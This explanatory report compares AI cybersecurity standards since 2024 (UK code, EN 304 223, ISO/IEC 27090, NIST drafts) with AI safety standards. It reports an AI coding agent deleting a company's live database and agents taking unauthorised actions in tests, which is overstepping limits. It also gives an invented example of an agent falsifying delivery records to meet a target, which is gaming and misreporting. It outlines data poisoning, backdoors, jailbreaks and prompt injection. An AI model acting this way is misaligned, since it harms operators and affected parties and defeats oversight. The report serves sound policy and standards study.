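# The rise of AI cybersecurity standards relative to AI safety standards since 2024

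## What separates an AI security standard from an AI safety standard?

A technical standard is a written specification that many organisations agree to follow, so that buyers, regulators and engineers know what to expect of a product or the company behind it. Since 2024, governments and standards bodies have published several AI cybersecurity standards. The UK government published a code of practice in January 2025, ETSI followed with a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026. Other standards deal with AI safety, and people in the field disagree about whether the security work helps the safety work or replaces it. They also disagree about what "security" and "safety" mean.

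AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and infrastructure they depend on, from deliberate attack. AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing harm, whether or not anyone attacks or misuses them. A system can have one without the other. A self-driving car may drive well but let a stranger take it over remotely, while a medical system may keep its records from thieves but harm patients through biased diagnoses.

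Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with an old problem from computer networks. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, a sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver computes it again, and a mismatch shows that the message was corrupted. This works against accidents, but an attacker who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The sender wants the message to arrive intact in both cases, but a tool that is good enough for accidents may not work against an attacker.

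### Three cases that belong to both

Language models learn from huge collections of text, and an attacker can poison this training data by planting documents that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. About 250 planted documents compromised models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

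Data poisoning is a security problem because an attacker causes it, but the damage appears in how the finished model treats its users, and accidents can cause much the same damage. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists deliberate poisoning alongside accidental mislabelling and the accidental omission of some groups' faces from the data. It recommends the same data-quality procedures to guard against all three.

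Jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts designed to get round a developer's safeguards, is harder to classify. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapons advice attacks its safeguards but doesn't steal the model, corrupt its data or take it offline, and the people in danger are third parties who may never have used it. Lin and colleagues count this as a security matter because the user acts deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Under these definitions, weapons advice is mainly a safety problem.

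Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Where a developer has built no safeguard, a user may be able to get that help just by asking a plainly worded question, in which case the harm involves no attack to defend against.

The last case involved no attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent (an AI system that writes code and runs commands with little supervision) deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting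 a storage volume, which also deleted the live data. The hosting company, Railway, later restored all the data.

Railway's chief executive said the agent held a token with full permissions. The access rules therefore allowed the deletion, although PocketOS had never asked for it. The episode is a clear case of misbehaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised action by an AI system, whatever its cause. It is a much less clear case of misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The agent's explanation was that it had guessed wrongly about what the command would delete. A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, but the reporting gives no sign of a hostile aim.

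In tests, AI agents fairly often take actions that the user has not authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and specified the unauthorised actions for each one. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents took such an action 19.2% of the time. The rate was higher under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6%). The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so these figures measure what agents do when no access control stops them, not accident rates for products in use. Still, a defence built only to catch attackers would miss many of these actions.

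### How published definitions differ

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) write in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define AI security and AI safety inconsistently. Their definition of AI security combines the familiar protection of AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and tampering with "ensuring AI accountability". They add accountability because agents now act with permissions borrowed from people, and someone has to be able to inspect and control what the agents do. By that definition, the PocketOS deletion is at least partly a security failure.

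They define AI safety more loosely, as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. But the catalogue they build on these definitions covers technical threats in much more detail, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It has 25 safety categories, mostly about harmful content that users might enter or systems might produce. An agent that exceeds its instructions with no attacker present doesn't clearly fit anywhere in the catalogue, although the definition of safety plainly covers it.

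The argument predates AI agents. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues distinguished a narrow reading of AI cybersecurity from a broad one. The narrow reading covers attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which let outsiders read or change what they should not, or put the system out of service. The broad reading adds features such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and transparency. They adopted the narrow reading for their survey but did not discard the broad one, arguing that the features overlap in practice. Human oversight, for example, helps catch both ordinary faults and the odd behaviour that follows a cyberattack.

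Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, draws the line differently, using definitions from outside AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety in standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Computer security commonly means enforcing a policy. The owner divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach, whether or not anyone acted maliciously. Singhal concludes that the safety frameworks leading AI developers write for themselves are closer to security, since the developer sets the limits and then checks whether the model stays inside them. This is a minority usage, but it covers a case that definitions based on intent miss, in which a system obeys every rule its owner wrote and still does harm that the public would never have accepted.

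The confusion is mostly about what "safety" means. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* in February 2025 agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. Some used "safety" to mean only that a system works reliably, like a car that stops at red lights, while others included deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks.

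A standard's scope clause, the opening passage that defines its subject, is a better guide to what it covers than its title. A standard is security-framed if its scope clause defines the subject as threats, attacks or vulnerabilities, and safety-framed if the clause defines it as harm to people, rights or society. EN 304 223 is clearly security-framed, because its scope clause, as reproduced by the Estonian standards body EVS (2025), presents the standard as a set of baseline security requirements and treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity.

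### Three things people mean by "security"

The word has another ambiguity, and this one causes more trouble in politics than in engineering. "AI security" can mean the security of AI systems, which is the sense above: the thing to protect is the model, its data and the machines it runs on. It can mean protection against crimes that people commit with AI. There the thing to protect is a victim of fraud, say, and the AI system may be working exactly as its makers designed it. Or it can mean national security, the defence of a state, its institutions and its population. (Political scientists call it securitization when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable.)

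The UK government conflated these on 14 February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists serious risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these are uses of a working AI system rather than attacks on one. The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work "won't change". The word "security" therefore refers to largely different problems in the institute's new name and in the title of EN 304 223.

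Standards committees also mix security with safety. ETSI's *TC SAI* page lists four areas of work for its committee on securing AI: defending AI systems from attack, countering threats from AI, using AI to strengthen defences, and the "societal security and safety aspects" of using AI. The committee's documents include one on preventing harm from generative AI, a subject readers might expect a safety committee to cover.

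### Who writes the standards

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three European standards organisations. The other two, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. According to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public standards portal, the committee's official scope is to serve European market and societal needs and primarily to support EU legislation, policies, principles and values. Another joint committee, JTC 13, handles cybersecurity in the narrow sense.

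The main international forum is ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its subcommittee SC 27 handles information security and privacy; ISO dates it to 1989 and lists the German standards body as its secretariat. Another subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI, dates from 2017 and has an American secretariat. The two have a formal liaison and can read each other's documents, but SC 27 is nearly thirty years older.

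NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It mostly issues voluntary frameworks and guidance, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Companies outside the United States use them too. In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes standards on both AI security and AI safety, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety".

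A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted under its own voting rules. A de facto standard is a specification that people widely follow even though no such body has adopted it.

### From proposal to publication

Most standards bodies work in roughly the same order, which AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* reduces to six stages. ISO's guide to voting shows how slow they can be:

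- **Proposal.** Committee members vote for three months on whether to take up the work, and at least five must support it actively and nominate experts.
- **Preparation.** A working group writes a draft. Its members act as independent experts and do not represent their countries.
- **Committee.** National bodies comment on successive drafts until they reach consensus.
- **Enquiry.** The draft goes to all of ISO's national members for three months of comment and voting.
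- **Approval.** Members vote yes or no on the final text over two months.
- **Publication.** ISO's central secretariat issues the standard.

A draft must pass two tests at the enquiry stage and again at the approval stage. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating members must favour it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. The second test can be harder to pass. Suppose a committee has 30 participating members, of whom 21 vote in favour and 9 against. The draft has more than two-thirds support, but it fails because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten members from outside the committee also vote yes, the negative share drops to 22.5% and the draft passes. A determined minority can therefore delay a standard. ISO/IEC 27090 was at the preparatory stage when Bezombes and colleagues surveyed the field in March 2023, and it came out three and a half years later.

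Standards bodies can shorten the procedure. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the standards that support the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm CMS, the package reduced the number of stages and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller drafting group. CMS also reports that several members of the technical committee warned that these changes could undermine consensus.

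### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A standard is voluntary unless something outside it makes compliance mandatory. In its text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but even a "shall" binds only those who claim to meet the standard.

Law is the most visible source. The European Commission can ask the European bodies for a standard in support of a particular EU law. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act explains that, once the standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the legal provisions and, if it does, submits the reference for the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply some other way, but it must then show for itself that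 it meets those requirements. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists EN 18286:2026, on quality management under the AI Act, as adopted in July 2026 and in effect through this route from 14 October 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them, according to Singhal. Each developer therefore writes the text that binds it, without a vote by a standards committee.

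Buyers can also make a standard compulsory without legislation. A ministry that writes a standard into a tender excludes every supplier who does not meet it. Security standards have long been used in procurement. Bezombes and colleagues mention the ISO 15408 series, which covers the evaluation and procurement of IT products with security functions. Private contracts can extend the requirement down the supply chain. If a bank requires its chatbot vendor to meet EN 304 223, the vendor becomes liable and has a strong reason to put the same clause in its contract with the company that supplies the model. Such a contract can also turn the standard's recommendations, worded with "should", into requirements. Insurers can apply similar pressure. Before covering a company against cyber losses, an insurer can ask which controls it has in place, using a published standard as the checklist. A company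 that has not adopted the standard may then pay more for cover or be refused it.

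## How did the main AI security standards come about?

The British government, an ISO/IEC subcommittee and the American agency NIST separately began work on AI security standards. The British and international projects have each led to a published standard, while NIST is still working on drafts.

### From British guidelines to a European standard

The British work began in November 2023, when the UK also hosted the first AI Safety Summit and announced its AI Safety Institute. That month, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other foreign partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, which were voluntary.

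On 15 May 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of technology policy, opened a consultation titled *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice, then taking the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. It argued that several standards bodies were already working on AI but paid little attention to baseline security. To support its case, it had commissioned a risk assessment, a review of existing research and a survey of 350 UK organisations.

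In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary security code for internet-connected consumer products, and Parliament later passed an act with mandatory requirements based on that code. A voluntary AI code could become law the same way, though DSIT did not propose that in 2024.

DSIT's consultation dealt with cyber risks to AI "rather than wider issues relating to AI, such as safety", and DSIT said work on those issues was "being led by other parts of government". The consultation also excluded cyber risks that stem from AI, such as criminals using a language model to write malware. DSIT therefore never meant the code to cover the whole field, and expected others, including the new AI Safety Institute, to handle the rest.

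DSIT nevertheless presented the code as a contribution to safety, calling cyber security "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems". This is reasonable, because a developer can't vouch for a model that an outsider may have altered. But security alone doesn't make a system safe.

The consultation closed on 9 August 2024 with 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 respondents to the main question supported the plan for a code followed by an ETSI standard, 11% opposed it, and 9% did not know. Each of the 12 principles in the draft code had between 83% and 90% support.

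These figures show that the plan was popular with people who follow security policy closely, but they are weak evidence of wider demand. About two-thirds of the responses came from organisations, many of them trade or membership bodies, and cybersecurity and IT professionals made up 44% of the individuals. Of the organisations that gave a location, 54% were in the UK and only 7% were elsewhere in Europe, where the eventual standard would have the most formal weight. The main questions were about the proposed code, so the answers don't show how respondents would have ranked security against safety.

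Respondents agreed less on whether the draft gave companies enough guidance: 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT incorrectly described the 45% as a majority and cited this support as one reason not to add more detailed provisions. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos, who also co-leads a project on language model risks at OWASP, a non-profit group for software security.

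Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory requirements straight away. DSIT rejected both positions, citing the support for its own plan. A general election had changed the governing party halfway through the consultation, but the new government kept the plan for the code. It also promised legislation, with the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, writing in the foreword that ministers would place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". In January 2025, the official British position was therefore that security rules for all AI should be voluntary, and that a few frontier developers should face a law meant to promote safe development.

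DSIT published the final code on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the government renamed the AI Safety Institute. In response to the consultation, it had added a thirteenth principle, on what to do when a model is retired or passes to a new owner. It had also added a category of "affected entities", for people and technologies that AI systems affect indirectly. The category is one of the few places where the code extends beyond those who build, run or use the system.

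The ministry chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the process is usually fast, and anyone can read the standards for free. Free access matters to start-ups that only want to know whether a standard applies to them. The German standards body DIN listed the final draft of the rival ISO/IEC (2026) text at €233.60, which is a nuisance for a company that small.

DSIT had hoped to submit the code to ETSI in September 2024, but when it published the code in January 2025, it still described the submission as a future step. On 23 April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items across five phases of an AI system's life. DSIT had already given the specification's number in January, so ETSI had evidently planned for the project before the formal submission.

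ETSI credits the specification to its committee on securing AI, but most of the content came from DSIT and, before that, from the NCSC. The committee's members include government bodies, international organisations and cybersecurity experts. Its chair, Scott Cadzow, co-wrote the 2023 ENISA report that used the narrow definition of AI cybersecurity.

ETSI then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025. A technical specification needs only the approval of the responsible committee, whereas a European Standard must also pass a vote of Europe's national standards bodies. Those bodies must then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, which is why Estonia's standards body, EVS, has its own edition.

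None of this obliges a company to comply, and the label "European Standard" does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with EU law. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a separate document, prEN 18282, for the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act.

When the British government published DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it promised to update the code and the guide to match ETSI's eventual texts, but the code seems not to have changed. On 19 May 2026, more than five months after ETSI adopted the EN, the history on the code's web page still listed only its publication on 31 January 2025. The current requirements are therefore in the EN, and a contract that refers only to "the UK code" may point to an older text.

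### ISO/IEC 27090 and its change of scope

Work on the international standard began before work on the British one. Working group 4 of SC 27, which deals with security controls, began drafting ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a practitioner website run by the company IsecT. As usual at ISO, national bodies made the formal request and their experts did the writing, so no single ministry had the role that DSIT had in Britain.

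SC 27's committee draft of ISO/IEC 27090 was open for comment until 21 March 2024, two months before DSIT complained of limited attention to baseline security. The respondents who thought a further standard unnecessary therefore had some reason to think so. However, ISO/IEC 27090 explains attacks and possible defences, while the British code sets out what each party in the supply chain should do, in provisions that a company can check off.

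National bodies put the next draft out for comment in April 2025. BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025) is dated 16 April, and the German comment period ran until 9 July. ISO registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 and published the standard on 14 October 2026.

The standard's subject narrowed during drafting, at least in its English title. The committee draft defined its scope as guidance on "security threats and failures" in AI systems, and the scope clause of the 2025 draft kept that phrase (ISO/IEC, 2025). By then, however, the English title mentioned only security threats. The German title of the same draft still mentioned both, *Sicherheitsbedrohungen und Fehlern*.

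By March 2026 the failures had gone from the English text altogether. The title of the final draft from ISO/IEC referred to "security threats and compromises", and the scope clause covered only those specific to AI systems. The published ISO/IEC standard has the same scope, under the title *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. (DIN was still using the old German title in June 2026, presumably because nobody had got round to changing it.)

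Replacing one noun narrowed the scope given in the title. An AI system can fail without an attacker, as the coding agent did when it deleted PocketOS's database, but in security a "compromise" usually means that someone has got past the defences. The early scope clause could have led readers to expect advice on both kinds of problem, but with the final wording they should expect advice only on attacks and their results.

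The contents probably changed less than the title. The early scope clause mentioned failures, but its next sentence covered only the consequences of security threats and how to detect and mitigate them. ISO27001security says the published text covers at least a dozen kinds of deliberate attack, with about a page on each. They include data poisoning, model theft, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. The most likely explanation is that SC 27 had been writing about attacks all along and eventually changed the title to match.

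SC 27 also dropped the words "Guidance for" from the title between the March and June versions of the final draft, but ISO still describes the standard as guidance. It is therefore voluntary, and auditors cannot certify companies against it.

The narrow scope has drawn criticism from within the profession. While the final draft was awaiting publication, ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* complained that the text neglected design flaws, bugs, insiders, and harm to anyone other than the system's owner, "not least, humankind and the biosphere". The post also conceded that it is extremely hard to standardise a field that changes daily when each ISO standard takes three years or more.

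The complaint about insiders and bugs is stronger, because security teams deal with both every day. The complaint about humankind is harder to blame on SC 27, because SC 42 is responsible for AI in general. There is a gap only if nobody else writes the missing standard.

A companion standard on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, is somewhat behind. It gives guidance on privacy risks in AI systems, such as attackers extracting personal data from a trained model. The project began on 3 February 2023, according to the ISO/IEC (2025) entry in DIN's catalogue, and belongs to a different SC 27 working group, which covers identity management and privacy technologies. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* described the text as essentially complete in December 2025, with national bodies due to vote by the end of February.

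ISO registered the final draft of ISO/IEC 27091 on 13 July 2026. It was still at that stage on 12 October, two days before ISO/IEC 27090 was published. ISO/IEC 27090 took seven months to get from that stage to publication. At the same pace, ISO/IEC 27091 would be published in February 2027.

### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST has two AI security projects, and each adapts a document that security teams already use. The first is a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that an organisation should aim for, such as knowing which systems it owns or being able to restore them after an attack. A profile explains what each outcome means in a particular field and which ones deserve priority there.

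NIST traces its *Cyber SI Profile*, as it now calls the project, to discussions with "many in the cybersecurity community", according to the project's web page. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST published a concept paper in February 2025 and held a workshop that April, followed by a series of meetings with interested specialists. On 16 December 2025, eight days after ETSI adopted its EN, NIST released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and asked for comments by 30 January 2026. Two of the draft's nine authors work for NIST and the other seven for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

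The draft covers more ground than the British code. Megas and colleagues divide it into three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first is AI security in the strict sense. The third covers cyber risks that stem from AI, which DSIT had excluded. The American draft is still no closer to being a safety standard, because all three areas concern attackers and defenders.

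The draft received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with DSIT's 123 responses, because a single organisation can submit dozens of comments on one draft. The number of comments does help explain why progress was slow. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026, and on 14 November it still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The latest version at that point was from December 2025, and NIST had planned to issue the next one, the first full public draft, during 2026.

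The second project grew out of the first. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, participants at the April 2025 workshop asked for something closer to instructions. The agency turned to Special Publication 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as giving each account only the permissions it needs. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system and adapts them to it. For a coding agent, an overlay could spell out how the rule on permissions applies to the agent's access tokens, which were the source of the problem at PocketOS.

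NIST released the concept paper on 14 August 2025. It proposes five overlays: for organisations that use generative AI assistants, for those that use predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast, such as a credit-scoring model), for single agents, for groups of agents, and for AI developers. Only the predictive AI overlay has got much further. NIST released an annotated outline of it on 8 January 2026, with early feedback due by 13 February. NIST (2026) said the material would go into two later reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A.

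The most visible change since then has been the project's name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and on 20 October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The five use cases did not change, and the new term covers credit-scoring models as well as more powerful systems. Documents issued before the order keep their old titles, so both names remain in use.

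Neither American project has produced anything binding. The framework behind the profile is voluntary for private companies, and the profile will be too. The overlays could have more force, at least inside the government. US information security rules already require federal agencies to choose safeguards for their own systems from the SP 800-53 catalogue, and an overlay would fit into that process. The White House or an individual agency could make using an overlay compulsory, which would affect AI suppliers through their contracts with those agencies. But on 2 December 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on the overlay project's page, and NIST had not issued a draft overlay for AI agents.

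## What do AI security standards require when an AI system misbehaves?

EN 304 223 sets the firmest AI security requirements so far, since NIST's work is still in draft and ISO/IEC 27090 is only guidance. It requires companies that follow it to limit what an AI system can access and to log what the system does. It recommends, but does not require, that people be able to oversee the system and that someone read the logs.

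### Requirements and recommendations in EN 304 223

Most provisions in ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assign a task to a developer, who creates or adapts a model or system, or to a system operator, who deploys and maintains it in an organisation. A company that builds an AI tool for its own staff is both a developer and a system operator.

Of the 72 provisions, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should", and four use both. Under one of those four, a company "shall" carry out due diligence on an outside provider and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard.

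| Phase | Principles | Only "shall" | Only "should" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 Awareness of threats; 2 Secure design; 3 Threats and risks; 4 Human responsibility | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Development | 5 Assets; 6 Infrastructure; 7 Supply chain; 8 Documentation; 9 Testing | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Deployment | 10 Communication with users and others affected | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 11 Updates; 12 Monitoring | 3 | 5 | 0 |
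| End of life | 13 Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 45 | 23 | 4 |

Maintenance, the phase when a system is in use, is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements. The two principles that matter most for misbehaviour are human responsibility (Principle 4) and monitoring (Principle 12). Seven of their nine provisions use only "should", compared with 16 of the 63 under the other principles.

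In its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written for the April 2025 version of the text, ETSI expects companies to follow each recommendation unless it is inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model they use. But a company can ignore all 23 recommendations and still meet every requirement.

### Provisions that apply to misbehaviour

Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to a general rule against misbehaviour. It requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and "AI system failure". Because it covers failure, it goes beyond security in the narrow sense.

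ETSI does not define failure, though, and "withstand" suggests coping with a breakdown. An agent that runs smoothly while entering false data has not broken down in the usual sense. The advice on this provision in ETSI's guide is mostly about attackers. It covers threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) and input checks to stop prompt injection, and it briefly mentions recovery from failures.

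Provision 5.1.2-6 is more useful because it limits the damage an AI system can do, whatever the cause. It requires that the system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job, and that someone assess the risk of granting them. The guide explains that the rule is needed both because an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and because an attacker can coerce it.

ETSI also advises operators to consider every state that a model could be in, including states that nobody designed or expected, and to ask what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. It suggests showing a security specialist the full list of permissions and asking what harm those permissions could allow. A specialist would probably have objected to the PocketOS token, which gave a coding agent full permissions.

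This provision allows an agent the permissions it "needs". An agent whose job is to update records needs permission to change them, and that permission also lets it enter false information.

Three provisions deal with human oversight. Provision 5.1.4-1 recommends building in the means for people to oversee the system, and 5.1.4-2 recommends making its outputs easy to assess. Provision 5.1.4-3 uses "shall", but only "where human oversight is a risk control". An organisation that relies on human oversight to reduce a risk must build and maintain technical measures to make that oversight work.

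Oddly, a company takes on this requirement only if it appoints a human reviewer. The provision does at least stop a company from claiming human oversight when its reviewer has no means of understanding or stopping the system. ETSI's guide warns against screens that train people to click "approve" and suggests measuring how often reviewers make the right decision.

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test everything they release "as part of a security assessment process". Operators must also test a system before deploying it. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or list the behaviours to test, and it only recommends using independent testers. A developer could therefore test its agent against many attacks without checking what it does when an honest manager sets it a difficult target. That would be a serious omission, because the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested exceeded their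 authority more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions.

Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log what the system and its users do. After that, the provisions on monitoring are all recommendations:

- Operators should analyse the logs for unwanted outputs, anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2).
- Operators and developers should monitor the system's internal states where this could help them deal with security threats or support later security analysis (5.4.2-3).
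- They should also track performance, so that they notice changes in behaviour that could affect security (5.4.2-4).

The recommendation on analysing logs is the broadest of these. ETSI's examples of causes include data drift, a change over time in the data a system receives, which can happen without an attack. A company that followed this recommendation carefully would have a good chance of catching any kind of misbehaviour. But because the analysis is not required, a company that met only the requirements would store the logs and might never analyse them.

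ETSI slightly tightened its wording on internal states between April and December 2025. The earlier text recommended monitoring them where developers and operators "feel" that it could help, and the final text drops the word "feel".

The guide sets few expectations for companies that build on someone else's model. In ETSI's worked example of a chatbot that uses an outside provider's model, the company does not monitor the model's internal states, because another party runs the model. It does not check for drift either, because the model does not learn from users' prompts. Both choices are sensible for a simple chatbot, but companies often build agents on outside models too, and a model that never changes can still misbehave from its first day.

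### Cost and corporate risk tolerance

Once an operator has identified the risks, provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires it to apply controls. The operator chooses them using "a range of considerations", including cost, in line with its own "corporate risk tolerance". The provision is mandatory ("shall"), but it lets the operator decide how much risk to accept.

Suppose a check on an AI system costs £40,000 a year and is expected to save the operator £15,000 in losses and its suppliers £60,000. The total savings exceed the cost, but an operator that counts only its own losses would reject the check, and could still meet the provision.

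ETSI's guide recommends scoring each risk by likelihood, impact and the organisation's tolerance. It rates bias and prompt injection as high risks for a chatbot used in recruitment but low risks for one that summarises internal documents. It also tells operators to include regulatory risk, so if the law fines companies for harming outsiders, the operator's assessment counts some of that harm as a cost.

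This flexibility makes sense because the same standard applies to banks and small charities, and no single list of controls would suit both. Security teams also routinely let the owner of an asset accept a risk to it, which is fair when the owner bears the loss, but an AI system's mistakes often harm other people. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by society's values, whereas the security standard lets the operator decide which risks to accept.

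The provision covers only the choice of controls for risks the operator has identified. The requirements to log actions and limit permissions apply separately.

### How to check compliance

Assessors have a lot to interpret in terms such as "withstand" and "risk tolerance". ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. EN 304 223 lists the companion document as a reference, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. The guide excludes advice on verifying conformity.

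ETSI's earlier security standard for internet-connected consumer devices has a companion specification that describes how to test products against the standard's requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying that the specification makes test results comparable.

AI systems will be harder to assess than devices such as cameras. A tester can check fairly quickly whether a camera has an easily guessed password, but the result of a test of whether an agent withstands unexpected inputs depends on which inputs the tester tries. TS 104 216 could clear up some of the ambiguity, for instance by explaining what counts as a system failure, but it would not turn the recommendations in EN 304 223 into requirements.

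### The threats in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 is organised by type of attack. Besides poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, ISO27001security lists several others:

- Evasion means misleading a model with carefully crafted inputs.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Model inversion recovers information about the training data from the model's outputs.
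- Output injection uses what the model produces to attack something downstream.

For each threat, the standard describes the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. A separate clause covers how the mitigations interact with the threats and with one another. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk, so a team can look up, for example, which attacks could affect its training data.

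This arrangement suits an engineer who wants to understand a particular attack, but it has no obvious place for an agent that misbehaves on its own.

ISO27001security also criticises the emphasis on detecting threats. Some controls work even when nobody has noticed a problem. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whether an attacker has taken control or the agent has misunderstood its task. Such general controls are the most useful against misbehaviour. ISO/IEC 27090 does recognise that ordinary cybersecurity remains essential, and has a clause on applying it.

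### A purchasing agent that falsifies records

What the standards require depends heavily on whether an attacker is involved, as an invented example shows. A manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent reads suppliers' emails, places orders and enters delivery dates in the company's records. Suppliers owe the company a discount when they deliver late. A shipment due on 10 March arrives on 14 March, but the agent records the date as 10 March, so the company loses its discount.

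In the first case, the supplier has hidden an instruction in an email to make the agent record every delivery as on time. This is prompt injection. In the second case, nothing in the emails is deceptive. The company has told the agent to get 95% of orders delivered on time, and the agent has found that changing dates is the easiest way to reach the target. This is misalignment, because the agent falsifies the records instead of getting orders delivered on time, as the company wanted.

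The false entry and the loss are the same in both cases. The table shows how EN 304 223 applies to each.

| Provision | Instruction hidden in an email | Falsification to meet a target |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure (5.1.2-2) | Required | Absent, unless falsification counts as failure |
| Limit permissions (5.1.2-6) | Required | Required |
| Analyse threats (5.1.3-1) | Required | Absent, unless a threat can exist without an attacker |
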